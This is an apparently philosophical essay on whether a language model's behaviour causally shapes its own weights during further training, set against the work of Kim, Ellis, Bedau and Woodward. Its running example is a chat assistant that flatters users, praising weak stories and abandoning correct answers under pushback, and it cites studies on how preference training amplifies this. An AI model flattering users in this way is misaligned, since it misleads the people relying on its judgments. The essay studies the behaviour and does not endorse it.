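# Downward causation in AI training: can a model's behaviour shape its own weights?

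## What the question asks and how a model's weights change

Downward causation is causation that runs from a property of a whole system to that system's parts. The social scientist Donald Campbell coined the term in 1974, and philosophers have mostly debated it in connection with minds and brains. The question can be posed unusually precisely for artificial intelligence, because the parts of a trained model are numbers that an engineer can read, and a written program changes them. A model's behaviour depends on those numbers, and developers who train the model further often change them in response to that behaviour. The question is whether the behaviour causes the change or whether only lower-level events do.

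Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that tends to flatter its users. When users paste in a short story and ask whether it is ready to send to a magazine, the assistant usually calls it wonderful and occasionally points out that the ending falls flat. Users press the approval button more often after praise. The company trains the assistant on those button presses, its weights change, and afterwards it praises weak stories more often. What caused the weights to change? Possible answers include the button presses, the training program, the particular replies that earned approval, and the assistant's tendency to flatter, without which there would have been few such replies to approve. A sceptic will say that the old weights and the program caused the whole change, and that "flattery" is just a convenient name for the result.

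The example is invented, and the causes of flattery in real models are more complicated. OpenAI partly blamed user approval for GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that much of the trait usually appears before training on human preferences. They tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) is consistent with this. In three collections of human judgments, people preferred somewhat more validating replies on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. The example therefore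 assumes only that the assistant already flatters, whatever the cause, and that its users reward it for doing so.

### Weights, outputs and dispositions

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns text into probabilities. Its *weights* are the numbers in the calculation, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Together they determine how the network responds to any input. Given the user's story and question, the network computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. A separate routine picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The calculation then runs again on the longer text. The finished reply is an *output*, one response on one occasion.

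A *disposition* is the general tendency behind such replies. Formally, it is the model's map from inputs to probabilities of outputs, which the model has even when nobody is using it. People usually talk instead about *traits*, which are broad dispositions described in everyday terms, such as flattery or honesty, and are much less precise than the map. Yang and colleagues measured flattery in three ways: how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it sides with opinions the user has stated, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. In the small model SmolLM3, between the end of its first broad training on text and its final release, the pushback score fell from 65.9% to 42.6% while the advice score rose from 41.2% to 74.5%. Because these scores can move in opposite directions, any claim that a model's flattery caused something has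 to specify the kind of flattery.

Philosophers say that one level *supervenes* on another when the higher level cannot differ unless the lower level differs too. Given a fixed network design and a fixed rule for drawing words, a model's disposition supervenes on its weights. Two copies of the assistant with identical weights have an identical tendency to flatter, so changing that tendency requires changing at least one weight. But different weights can produce the same disposition. For example, an engineer can swap two units inside the network, along with all their connections, and get a different list of weights that computes exactly the same thing. Each list of weights that produces a disposition is a *realisation* of it.

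A single output does not supervene on the weights alone. The same user can ask about the same story twice and get praise the first time and criticism the second, with no change in the weights, because the random numbers were different. According to Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), the underlying computation is deterministic, so the same inputs under the same conditions would produce the same output, although deliberate randomisation can make those conditions hard to reproduce. The weights, the input and the random numbers together determine the output.

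### One weight update

*Further training* means any change to the weights of an already trained model, and it proceeds in small steps. The flattering assistant can illustrate one such step.

A user's request is the input. The network and the random draws produce an output, such as a paragraph of praise. The user presses the approval button, which the program records as a score. The program then computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the training score would change with a slight change in each weight. It can't differentiate a button press, so it calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the probability of that paragraph, and multiplies the result by the score. Over many replies, the average of these products gives the direction in which expected approval rises. The program moves every weight a small distance in that direction. This makes the paragraph of praise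 slightly more probable, and very likely praise for other people's stories too, because the same weights serve every input.

Bickle and Mandik (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, adapt a picture of such training from the philosopher Paul Churchland. It shows a surface plotted over two weights, with the network's error as the height. Training begins at a random point high on the surface and follows a wandering path down to the lowest point. A full version would need a dimension for every weight. If the score is approval, the path climbs instead of descending, and for the assistant it begins wherever earlier training left the weights. The gradient gives only the slope at the current point, so where the path goes depends partly on where it starts.

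The assistant's behaviour enters this step both as the reply it happened to sample and as the set of probabilities it sampled from. Those probabilities are part of its disposition and would have been the same whichever reply it sampled.

### Four ways of training a model further

Developers often train a model by imitation. People or other models write suitable replies, and each update makes those replies more probable. The model being trained doesn't have to produce any outputs, so its outputs have no effect on the weights. Its disposition still affects the update, which is generally larger for an example that the current weights make improbable.

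In reward-based training, the model produces replies and something else scores them. Human scoring is slow, so developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of replies, and use its scores instead. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training is *on-policy* when the current model generates the replies being scored. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when RLHF makes a model flatter more, using an idealised version with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this version, flattery grows when flattering replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. The size of the shift also depends on how much the starting model's replies vary, so a model that corrects the user almost every time, or agrees almost every time, hardly changes.

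Filtering is a simpler method related to reward-based training. Developers sample several replies to each request, score them, keep the best and train the model to imitate those. The weights are updated as in imitation training, but the examples are the model's own. Shapira and colleagues found that a similar condition applies to filtering, where picking the best of several replies amplifies whatever is over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Reward-based training and filtering are both *selection of outputs*, training that scores a model's own outputs and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

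A less common method, evolution strategies, scores randomly altered copies of the model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to adjust every weight in models with up to eight billion weights. In each round, their program makes copies of the model, as few as 30, and adds a little random noise to every weight in each copy. It scores the copies' answers to the training questions, then shifts the original weights towards the noise of the copies that scored above average and away from the noise of the rest. This raised a three-billion-weight model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 10% to 60.5%, while the best of the reward-based runs on the same model reached 32.5%. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the resulting shift as an approximate gradient, which the program obtains without the usual calculation backwards through the network.

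The method scores each copy of the model as a whole. Qiu and colleagues had every copy choose the most probable word each time, without random draws, so that differences in score came from the weights alone. The update uses only each copy's score, not the text of its replies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its training goal concerns the relation between two outputs, a model's answer to a question and a further answer about the first. It contrasts reinforcing a single action with evaluating whole "patterns of life". For the flattering assistant, the company would be scoring thirty slightly different assistants, some slightly more flattering than others, which looks closer to selecting a disposition than to selecting a reply. But a copy's score depends only on its answers to the training questions, so any part of its disposition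 that those questions do not touch goes unscored.

### Three questions about causes

The question of whether a model's behaviour shapes its weights can be understood in three ways, and the answers can differ. It may be about whether a single output affects later weights, whether a disposition does, or whether either has causal power beyond that of the weights and the training process.

Under reward-based training, a single output can affect later weights. Suppose the random draws had gone the other way and the assistant had criticised the story's ending. The user would have withheld approval, the program would have computed a different gradient, and the new weights would have been different, even though the old weights, the user and the program were the same. The output is a separate event, a piece of text stored on a computer, that comes after the old weights and before the new ones. The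 old weights help to produce the reply, and the reply's score is used to calculate the new weights. Accepting this kind of loop doesn't require a theory of wholes and parts. One reply among many thousands may still make too small a difference to notice in the finished model.

Dispositions are harder because nobody can run the same comparison on them. Giving the assistant a weaker tendency to flatter requires changing its weights, and that change may then explain whatever follows. The idea that dispositions shape training still has some merit, because an assistant that never flatters gives its users no flattery to approve of. Shapira and colleagues make that dependence precise. Their derivation treats training as adjusting the probabilities of replies and leaves out the weights, so it applies equally to every set of weights that produces a given disposition. Actual training changes weights,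 however, and only approximates their ideal result. Two sets of weights that produce the same disposition might respond differently to the same update, in which case knowing the disposition would not be enough to predict where training leads.

A person can accept that a model's outputs and dispositions affect its later weights and still deny that they add any causal power to what the lower level does. Max Planck Law takes the reductionist side, holding that a trained network consists of numeric values and the rules for combining them, and that all the relevant causation happens there. On this account, a network's abilities are weakly emergent, meaning that they arise from the way its parts are organised. Strong emergence would require the whole to exert new causal forces on the parts.

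A replay of the training run shows why the reductionist has the easier position. The company stores the starting weights, the users' requests, the random numbers, the approvals and the program. A second computer under the same conditions can then repeat the run and reach the same final weights, and no instruction in the program mentions flattery. The replay reuses the stored approvals without explaining them, and users gave those approvals because they had just read something pleasant about their stories. This is a fair point for the other side, though the reductionist will answer that readers have parts too. Anyone who claims that the whole has extra power must find something this kind of account leaves out even when it includes the users. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Formulation of downward causation in the brain*, think they have found it in the brain. They propose that the algebraic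 structure between whole modules controls small-scale neural mechanisms through feedback, and they call this a "whole beats its parts" model. Such a claim needs a substantial argument, unlike the claim about single outputs, which can be supported by little more than a look at the training program.

### At one moment and over time

*Synchronic* causation would hold at a single moment, while *diachronic* causation runs from an earlier moment to a later one. At noon, before the company starts its training program, the assistant's weights give it a certain tendency to flatter. It is hard to make sense of the idea that this tendency acts on the noon weights, because they already fix it and there is no interval in which it could change them. The program then runs until one o'clock. The noon tendency helps determine which replies the assistant gives at the start of that hour, users approve of some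 of them, and by one o'clock the weights are different. The example suggests this diachronic claim, that the earlier tendency affects the later weights.

*Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), which defends downward causation, makes a similar distinction. It concedes that where nothing changes at either level, the lower-level starting state is enough to predict what follows. But when an athlete starts running, her higher-level state changes, and this alters the motion of molecules in her muscles. The essay also reports an opponent's view that downward causation occurs but can be fully restated in terms of low-level physics. A sceptic about the assistant can likewise reply that the noon weights did whatever the noon tendency supposedly did. Spreading the claim over an hour makes it intelligible but does not settle whether the disposition or its realisation is the cause.

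Both sides can agree that only the training algorithm changes the weights. If the company switches training off, the weights stay the same no matter how many users the assistant flatters. Defenders of downward causation accept the equivalent in physics. According to *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012), higher levels act through physical laws, without violating them, by constraining lower-level interactions. In the assistant's case, the algorithm determines how scores and gradients turn into new weights, and the assistant's replies are part of its input.

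## Arguments over whether a whole can act on its own parts

The neurophysiologist Roger Sperry defended a strong form of downward causation in 1969, when he wrote that conscious mental phenomena govern the flow of nerve impulses in the brain they arise from. He compared this to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its atoms and molecules along whether they "happen to like it or not", and to an eddy that sweeps drops of water round. He also accepted that conscious properties depend on the action of nerve cells, so in his view each level controls the other.

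Jaegwon Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, asks whether it is consistent to say that a whole is made up of its parts and also acts on them. An eddy is nothing but water molecules moving in a certain pattern. If their motion already makes the eddy what it is, it is hard to see what further effect the eddy could have on them.

David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind, distinguishes strong from weak downward causation in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). It is strong if nobody could deduce the whole's effect on its parts, even in principle, from the starting conditions and the lower-level laws. It is weak if someone could deduce the effect in principle but would not have expected it. Sperry's wheel is at most a weak case, because the positions and velocities of its atoms and the forces on them determine where they go next. For the flattering assistant, a strong claim would mean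 that nobody could deduce the new weights, even in principle, from the starting weights, the program, the random numbers, the requests and the approvals. A computer that replays the stored run and gets the same weights has in effect deduced them, so the strong claim fails for the assistant. It could still be true of the users who gave the approvals, but that would be a claim about human minds.

### A single moment and a stretch of time

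Kim accepts that large things can act on small ones. A one-kilogram vase falling from a window pushes air molecules aside, and no part of the vase has a mass of one kilogram, so the cause is a property of the whole. He sees a difficulty when a whole is supposed to act on its own parts, which he calls reflexive downward causation. He treats the synchronic and diachronic versions separately.

In the synchronic version, a whole has a property at a given moment because its parts have certain properties at that moment, and the whole is supposed to cause one of the parts to have one of those properties at the same moment. Kim objects that an object can use the causal powers of a property only if it already has the property. If the part is still acquiring its property, the whole does not yet have the property it needs in order to act on the part. The flattering assistant would face this problem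 if its tendency at noon had to set one of the noon weights that give it that tendency. Kim finds his principle plausible but concedes that someone could reject it and accept the circularity. Few people who talk about AI training would want to do so.

The diachronic version is not circular. Kim's example, borrowed from Sperry, is a bird in flight. The bird's position and motion at one time cause its tail to be somewhere else a moment later, even though the tail is part of the bird. The tail's later position did not help produce the bird's earlier motion. Kim considers such cases common and rather unremarkable, as when a man falls off a ladder and breaks his arm.

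The loop in AI training is also diachronic, because the assistant's weights at one o'clock play no part in making it flattering at noon. A critic who calls the loop circular is treating the noon weights and the one o'clock weights as the same, though many updates separate them.

### The exclusion argument

Kim has another objection, which works even when the cause comes before the effect. It is usually called the exclusion argument, and he thinks it defeats any emergent property, by which he means a property that depends on lower-level conditions but does not reduce to them. With the assistant's tendency to flatter in the role of the emergent property, the steps are these:

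1. A higher-level property can bring about a later higher-level property only by bringing about the lower-level conditions for it. The noon tendency can make the assistant more flattering at one o'clock only by producing suitable one o'clock weights.
2. The noon tendency has lower-level conditions of its own, the noon weights, and these guarantee it.
3. Suppose that the noon tendency causes the one o'clock weights, in the sense that, given the users and the program, it guarantees them.
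4. Then the noon weights guarantee them too, because they guarantee the tendency. By the same standard, the noon weights are a cause.
5. The noon weights do not cause the noon tendency. They fix it at the same moment, so the tendency is not a middle link in a chain from the earlier weights to the later ones.
6. The noon weights can therefore do all the explaining, and the tendency has no work left, unless someone gives a positive reason to think that it contributes something.

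Kim adds that a different definition of causation does not help. Even if a cause is a condition without which the effect would not have happened, he thinks the lower-level conditions still qualify as causes and the higher-level property is still dispensable.

A single reply is a real middle link in the causal chain, because it comes after the noon weights and they do not guarantee it. The argument threatens only the disposition, which the weights fix completely and without delay.

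The supposition in step 3 overstates what the disposition can guarantee. Two copies of the assistant can have the same disposition but different lists of weights, for example if two internal units are swapped in one copy. If the company trains both on the same replies and approvals, they end up with different lists because they started with different ones. The disposition could therefore guarantee, at most, something less specific than the exact later weights, such as how flattering the assistant will be after training.

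Kim's own solution is reduction, and a model's disposition suits it well. In a reduction, a scientist defines a property by its causes and effects, finds the lower-level property that fills this role, and explains how it does so. In Kim's simplified example, a gene is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring, and DNA turns out to do that. A disposition, as a map from inputs to probabilities of outputs, is already defined by its role. The weights fill that role, and the network's arithmetic explains how they make a compliment likely when a user shares a story.

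Once a property reduces in this way, each instance of it has exactly the causal powers of its realisation on that occasion, a rule Kim calls the causal inheritance principle. By this rule, the assistant's flattery did help to change its weights, because having that flattery at noon was nothing more than having the weights it had then. The flattery has the causal power of those weights and no more. Kim doubts that such a property should still be called higher-level, and suggests treating levels as levels of description. "Its flattery changed its weights" would then be a true causal explanation in everyday words, and an engineer could describe the same cause in numbers.

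Two replies to Kim try to give the whole a larger role than this. Sydney Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, supposes that parts can have latent powers that appear only when the parts are arranged in certain ways, and he too finds no problem with diachronic downward causation. Symons (2002), in *Emergence and Reflexive Downward Causation*, characterises emergent properties by the effects that structural relations have on the causal powers of the parts. Nothing in a neural network requires latent powers, because a weight multiplies its input in the same way whether the assistant is flattering or blunt. Symons's idea fits better, because the effect of a small change to one weight on the assistant's replies depends on all the weights around it. But the relations among the weights are part of the network's design and its list of weights, so a reductionist can count them among the lower-level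 facts.

### Ellis's kinds of top-down causation

In *Top-down causation and emergence*, George Ellis tests whether a higher level affects a lower one by changing the higher-level conditions and looking for a difference below. For example, compressing a gas makes its molecules move faster. He also looks for many different lower-level states that count as the same higher-level state and lead to the same higher-level outcome. Billions of arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature and pressure, and the gas laws hold for all of them.

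Ellis distinguishes five kinds of top-down causation. In the simplest, algorithmic causation, a system's structure and starting conditions determine what its parts do, as a computer's wiring and software determine what its transistors do. In non-adaptive information control, feedback keeps a system near a fixed goal, as in a thermostat. Adaptive selection has no preset goal. Entities vary, a selection process keeps some variants and rejects others, and the next round starts from the survivors. Polar bears have genes for white fur and American black bears have genes for black fur because they live in different places. Adaptive information control combines feedback with selection of the goals themselves, as when an animal learns from experience to respond to a sound. Intelligent top-down causation adds symbols and deliberate plans. In Ellis's example, the design of a jumbo jet leads people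 to move billions of atoms into place.

In setting this out, he mentions artificial neural networks only briefly, naming them alongside genetic algorithms as computational models of adaptive selection. He says more about living brains, whose plasticity he attributes to minute-by-minute selection among groups of neurons.

Reward-based training on user approval resembles adaptive selection. Random sampling produces varied replies, users approve some of them, and the updates change the weights accordingly. But in Ellis's account, the context influences the system that adapts to it, as the Arctic shapes the bear's genes. By the same reasoning, users' liking for praise shapes the assistant's weights, and the higher-level cause is a fact about the users. The claim that the assistant's own flattery is also a higher-level cause requires the additional premise that its existing tendency to flatter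 affects which replies are available for selection. That is plausible, but Ellis's classification does not establish it, and the exclusion argument still applies to it.

### Programs that direct electrons

The exclusion argument can also be applied to the weights, because they are not the lowest level. They are numbers, and a computer stores each number as a pattern of electrical charge. If the weights leave flattery no causal role, the charges may leave the weights none either. Kim could answer that stored numbers reduce to charges and inherit their causal powers, and he would give the same kind of answer for flattery.

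Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, argue more boldly that programs, algorithms and data are abstract things with causal powers of their own. One of their examples is a simple sorting program, which goes through a list, compares neighbouring items and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Other software translates the program through several computer languages until it becomes a timed series of voltages on transistors. When the voltage on a transistor's gate passes a threshold, a channel opens and current flows. In the physicist's equations, the voltage adds a time-varying term to the electrons' energy, which alters where they go. If the operator loads a different program on the same machine, different currents flow, and Ellis and Drossel take this dependence as causation.

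Few people would dispute the engineering, but their conclusion is controversial. They argue that physics is not causally complete by itself, and becomes so only in combination with its logical, social, psychological and engineering context. They support this by pointing out that physicists cannot derive a working transistor from the basic equation for its ions and electrons, and have to bring in a series of approximations and further models. A reductionist can accept that and reply that it shows only a limit on what physicists can derive. The reductionist can also point out that loading another program means putting other charges into the computer's memory, which again raises Kim's question of why those charges aren't enough to cause everything the program is said to cause.

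Ellis and Drossel have a better reply to this than the appeal to failed derivations. The same sorting procedure can run on many kinds of hardware and in many computer languages, and the list comes out sorted each time. An engineer can therefore change many physical details without changing the result, if the procedure stays the same. This is a reason to mention the procedure when explaining why the list is in order, though it doesn't show that physics is incomplete.

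Ellis and Drossel also discuss the training of neural networks. The final weights depend on which examples the network receives and in what order, and nobody could predict either from the data in the computer at the start. They conclude that the earlier lower-level state does not fix the later higher-level one. However, they concede that the outcome is fixed once a program and all its data are in memory. This concession covers an assistant that trains on a stored file of approvals, but not one that learns from live users, because new approvals keep arriving from outside. With live users, the computer's starting state does not fix the outcome because it does not include the users. Whether a starting state that included them would fix it is a separate question.

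Ellis and Drossel would say that, in one weight update, the training algorithm directs the electrons that store the new weights. Their argument is most convincing for the algorithm, which an engineer writes and can replace without changing the assistant's weights. It doesn't transfer easily to flattery, because the engineer can't make the assistant less flattering without changing those weights.

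### Causes at one level, constitution between levels

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, try to keep what people usually mean by top-down causation without any causes that cross levels. They count one thing as being at a lower level than another only if it is a working component in the mechanism for something the other does. A rod cell, for example, is at a lower level than the eye. A virus that kills a general is smaller than she is, but it is not at a lower level, because it is not one of her components.

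Craver and Bechtel hold that a mechanism is related to its components only by constitution, meaning that the organised activity of the components makes up the activity of the whole. They give several reasons for not calling this causation. Causes and effects are normally distinct, but speaking a sentence includes speaking its first half, and so does not cause it. Causation also usually runs one way, whereas any change in a mechanism as a whole is already a change in some of its components. They borrow another example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who found a cookbook explaining that microwaves speed up the molecules in food, which then rub together and produce heat. The mistake is to treat the heat as a product of the molecules' motion when it is that motion. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of these reasons is decisive.

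Their example of a tennis match shows how the translation works. When Hal starts to play, his muscle cells begin to use more glucose, which looks like a whole person acting on his own chemistry. But playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals reaching his muscles. These signals make the muscle cells use stored chemical energy, and the products of that reaction set off others that draw on more glucose. Each cause acts on something at its own level, and constitution connects the chemistry to the tennis.

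Their closest example to a weight update is the hero of *Citizen Kane*, who has a lasting memory of losing his mother and his sled in childhood. On the usual scientific account, the experience produces a pattern of activity in his brain, and repeated reactivation of that pattern changes the strengths of connections between cells. This explanation does not require his grief to act downward on his synapses.

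A weight update fits the same form. The assistant's praise of a story consists in a calculation that uses the weights. The calculation and the random draws produce a text, which leads a user to press a button. The program computes an update from the button press and the text, and the update changes the weights. The new weights constitute a slightly stronger tendency to praise. The reply is like the virus because it is a product of the network and not one of its components, so by this standard its effect on the weights doesn't cross levels.

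Kim's question remains after the translation, because Craver and Bechtel assume that higher-level causes exist and expressly leave open whether a mechanism has causal powers beyond those of its organised parts. On their account, we could say that the assistant as a whole won the user's approval, which no single weight could have done. Their account does not settle whether the assistant's flattery did anything that the organised weights did not.

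### Weak emergence and language models

Mark Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, offers a version of downward causation that accepts Kim's worry from the start. He distinguishes nominal, weak and strong emergence. A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it and its parts cannot. Water in a cup is transparent although a single molecule isn't, and flattery is emergent in this undemanding sense too. Strong emergence would add irreducible causal powers. Bedau thinks such powers are conceivable but finds no evidence that they play any part in contemporary science, and he notes that nearly every attempt to provide such evidence goes back to Sperry's account of consciousness.

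Weak emergence lies between these. A weakly emergent property follows from the lower-level facts, including outside inputs and chance events, but it can be derived only by simulating step by step how the parts interact. The causal powers of the whole consist entirely in those of the parts, so the two can't compete, and Bedau argues that downward causation of this kind is harmless. The whole keeps some independence in explanation because there is no shortcut for deriving its behaviour from the parts.

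In a training run, the lower-level facts would be the starting weights, the requests, the random draws, the approvals and the update rule. Bedau's simulation would work through the updates one at a time. The assistant's early flattery could then influence its later weights through the updates alone, without any additional force. Whether the resulting flattery is weakly emergent depends on whether it can be derived without simulating every update. Shapira and colleagues found a formula that does this for their idealised version of training. Where such a formula holds, Bedau would class the result as merely "resultant", like the roundness of a circle, which follows directly from the positions of its points. Real training follows the formula only approximately, so deriving its result may still require the full simulation.

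Reward-based training resembles a whole acting on its parts in one respect. The training program uses a single score for the assistant's complete reply when adjusting every weight in the network, whereas in the systems Bedau uses to illustrate his idea, each part changes according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. But the score is a stored number used in an ordinary calculation after the reply is finished, so this is downward causation in its weakest and most diachronic form.

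Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies Bedau's idea to large language models. He observes that each artificial neuron performs simple arithmetic, yet nobody can work out from the individual neurons what abilities the network will have. He cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could affect the outcome of training as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. He also discusses grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. He concludes that the abilities of these networks are genuinely emergent and compares them to collective phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology.

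Havlík's evidence supports no more than weak emergence. Weather is also extremely sensitive to starting conditions, and Havlík himself points out that such sensitivity does not make a system indeterministic. He also grants that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input unless randomness is deliberately added. He offers as a hypothesis Bedau's principle that the only way to find out what abilities training will produce is to carry it out. Even if that is right, the lower-level facts still determine which abilities appear.

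Li and colleagues (2025) followed the paths that training examples take through a large language model and found that the paths became more structured as the model began to generalise. They offered this as a mechanistic explanation. Havlík discusses their work but finds the explanation insufficient, because he thinks nobody could deduce the generalisation from the activity of each neuron, even in principle. That would be a claim of strong emergence if it meant that the complete lower-level facts left the ability undetermined. But his reason is the complexity of the network, which only makes the deduction harder to carry out. Bedau would count a full simulation as a deduction, however long it took.

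Most of the dispute Havlík reviews is about a separate question, whether abilities appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the sudden jumps could come from the choice of measure, since a measure that gives no partial credit can make steady progress look sudden. Du and colleagues answered that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text has fallen below a threshold, regardless of the measure. All these positions are compatible with the lower-level facts fixing everything. Even an ability that does appear suddenly might have no effect on later weights, so how suddenly abilities appear is poor evidence about downward causation.

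### What argument alone can settle

Conceptual argument is enough, without any experiment, to reject the idea that the assistant's tendency at noon sets the model's weights at noon, and to show that there is no paradox in a reply affecting the later weights of the model that produced it.

The parties disagree about whether a model's dispositions count as causes partly because they require different things of a cause. If a cause has to guarantee its effect, the weights will always qualify at least as well as the tendency they give rise to. James Woodward, replying to Kim, instead asks what would happen if someone intervened to change one or the other, and by that standard the tendency may have a stronger claim to being the cause.

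Kim and Ellis also disagree about the facts. Kim holds that different realisations of a property must differ in what they cause, or there would be no reason to count them as different, and he infers that such a property is of little use in scientific laws. The copy of the assistant with two units swapped is an awkward case for him, since its weights differ from the original's and yet it should go on flattering just as much after the same training. Ellis needs many realisations to be like this, because he thinks there is no reliable top-down action if the same higher-level state leads to different outcomes depending on how the lower level realises it. But swapped units are an easy case. Two assistants might have developed the same tendency to flatter through quite different training, with weights that no relabelling could match up, and we can't work out from any definition of causation whether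 an hour of the same users' approval would change them in the same way.

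## Accounts of causes as what makes a difference

According to James Woodward, one variable causes another if changing the first from outside would regularly change the second, or the probabilities of its values. He calls such an outside change an *intervention*. On this account, the assistant's flattery altered its weights if the weights would have turned out differently had an engineer made the assistant less flattering beforehand.

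Not every outside change to a variable shows whether that variable is a cause. When air pressure drops, a barometer needle falls and a storm often follows, although the needle does not cause the storm. Under Woodward's 2003 definition, an intervention on the needle must move it, override whatever normally moves it, affect the weather only through the needle if at all, and not coincide systematically with other causes of storms. Pushing the needle down with a finger meets these conditions, and no storm follows. *The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard 2023) explains that without the last two conditions, a change could reach the effect by another route and make a variable look like a cause when it isn't one. For example, lowering the air pressure brings down the needle and also brings on the storm.

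In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward allows only variables to be causes and effects. A cell membrane is a thing, so it cannot be a cause, but the voltage across it can. He agrees with Craver and Bechtel that a whole does not act on its own parts, and denies that scientists mean this when they talk about downward causation. His main example is the Hodgkin-Huxley model of how a nerve cell fires. The voltage across the whole membrane affects how well the channels embedded in it conduct, and the currents through the channels change the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley tested the downward effect, of the voltage on the channels, with a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels do, and the channels responded as the model predicted.

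A cause must also be distinct from its effect, and Woodward's test for this is what he calls independent fixability. Two variables pass if each can be set to any of its values whatever the value of the other. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail, because nobody can do the second without the first. The assistant's disposition at noon and its weights at noon also fail, because nobody can change the disposition while keeping every weight the same. But the noon disposition and the one o'clock weights pass, because an engineer could make the assistant blunt at noon and still overwrite its weights with any numbers at one o'clock. The test therefore allows the diachronic claim and rules out the synchronic one, the same division that Kim made.

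### Changing outputs while the weights stay fixed

Outputs are easy to intervene on. The company could build something like a voltage clamp for replies, software that sometimes replaces the network's reply with another. This leaves the noon weights unchanged but can change the user's verdict, and therefore the update. For a clean intervention, the software has to replace the reply everywhere, including in the log that the program trains on. Otherwise the program would combine the user's verdict on one text with the gradient for another.

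Changing the random numbers would also work, provided the program does not use them for something else that affects the weights, such as ordering the training examples. If it did, the numbers would also affect the weights by a second route, as air pressure affects the weather without acting through the barometer's needle.

The clamp could also control a pattern across many replies. Suppose the company takes two identical copies of the assistant and sets the share of replies that are praise to 90% for one copy and 10% for the other. If the copies have different weights an hour later, the share of praise caused the difference. This share is a higher-level variable, because many different sets of replies have the same share, and the company has changed it without touching the starting weights. People who use "behaviour" to mean what a model has actually done can therefore claim that its behaviour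 shapes its weights, and test the claim directly.

However, the share of praise describes a record of replies, not a disposition to flatter. With the clamp on, even an assistant with no such disposition would have a record full of praise.

### Baumgartner's objection

An engineer who wants to change the disposition has to change weights. Michael Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that, under Woodward's 2003 definitions, this dependence means that no property that supervenes on a lower level and is distinct from it can cause what the lower level causes.

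Applied to the assistant, the argument begins with the noon weights, which are a cause of the one o'clock weights because the program computes the new numbers from the old ones. The disposition is not an intermediate event, so this causal path bypasses it. An intervention on the disposition must not disturb causes that bypass it, but anything that changes the disposition also changes the noon weights. Nobody can therefore intervene on the disposition in the required sense, so by the definition the disposition causes nothing. Leaving the weights out of the causal diagram would not help, because the definition covers all causes, listed or not. The argument assumes less than Kim's exclusion argument, since the noon weights only have to be a cause of the later ones and need not be sufficient for them.

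Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. He amended his definitions so that an intervention on a higher-level variable may also change the lower-level variables on which it supervenes. Ordinary research already works this way. Medical researchers testing whether a drug cures a disease do not try to keep the chemistry constant while they vary who takes the drug. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that a higher-level variable's realisation is not a rival cause that could confound the experiment, because intervening on the variable changes its realisation to match at the same time. Under the amended definitions, the engineer may edit the weights to make the assistant less flattering, train it on the same users and compare the results.

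Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, accepts that this removes the contradiction but thinks it makes the conclusion too easy to reach. Two causal diagrams could describe the assistant. In one, the noon weights and the noon disposition both cause what happens next, while in the other only the weights do. Their predictions differ only for an experiment in which someone changes the disposition and keeps the weights the same, which is impossible. The amended definitions still always favour the diagram in which the disposition is a cause, so the preference cannot come from evidence. Woodward's answer, as Baumgartner reports it, is that diagrams that agree about every possible intervention represent the same causal structure. Baumgartner replies that the choice between them is then only a convention about how to draw them. *Higher-Level, Downward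 and Specific Causation* concedes his point about evidence and defends downward causation on other grounds, such as how stable and how specific a causal relation is.

Baumgartner is right about the evidence, so no experiment on AI training can show that a disposition contributes anything beyond the weights that realise it. But his objection is aimed at the view that mental properties are irreducible and have causal powers of their own. He accepts that a property which reduces to lower-level ones is unlikely to confound a test in this way. A model's disposition is such a property, because anyone with the weights and enough time could calculate it. The amended rule is therefore reasonable for the assistant, and experiments can test whether, when two assistants have the same disposition, it matters which weights produce it.

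### When the realisation makes no difference

Woodward made this question into a test for higher-level causes. Woodward (2019), in *Causal Complexity, Conditional Independence and Downward Causation*, presents talk of downward causation as a way to handle causal complexity by replacing a very large number of lower-level variables with a few higher-level ones. Suppose both sets of variables make a difference to some effect. Researchers fix the higher-level variables by intervention, then vary the lower-level ones in every way consistent with those fixed values. If the effect stays the same, the lower-level detail is conditionally irrelevant, and they lose nothing by explaining the effect at the higher level. Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, treats this as a requirement on downward causation itself, so a higher-level variable must have the same effect however the lower level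 realises it.

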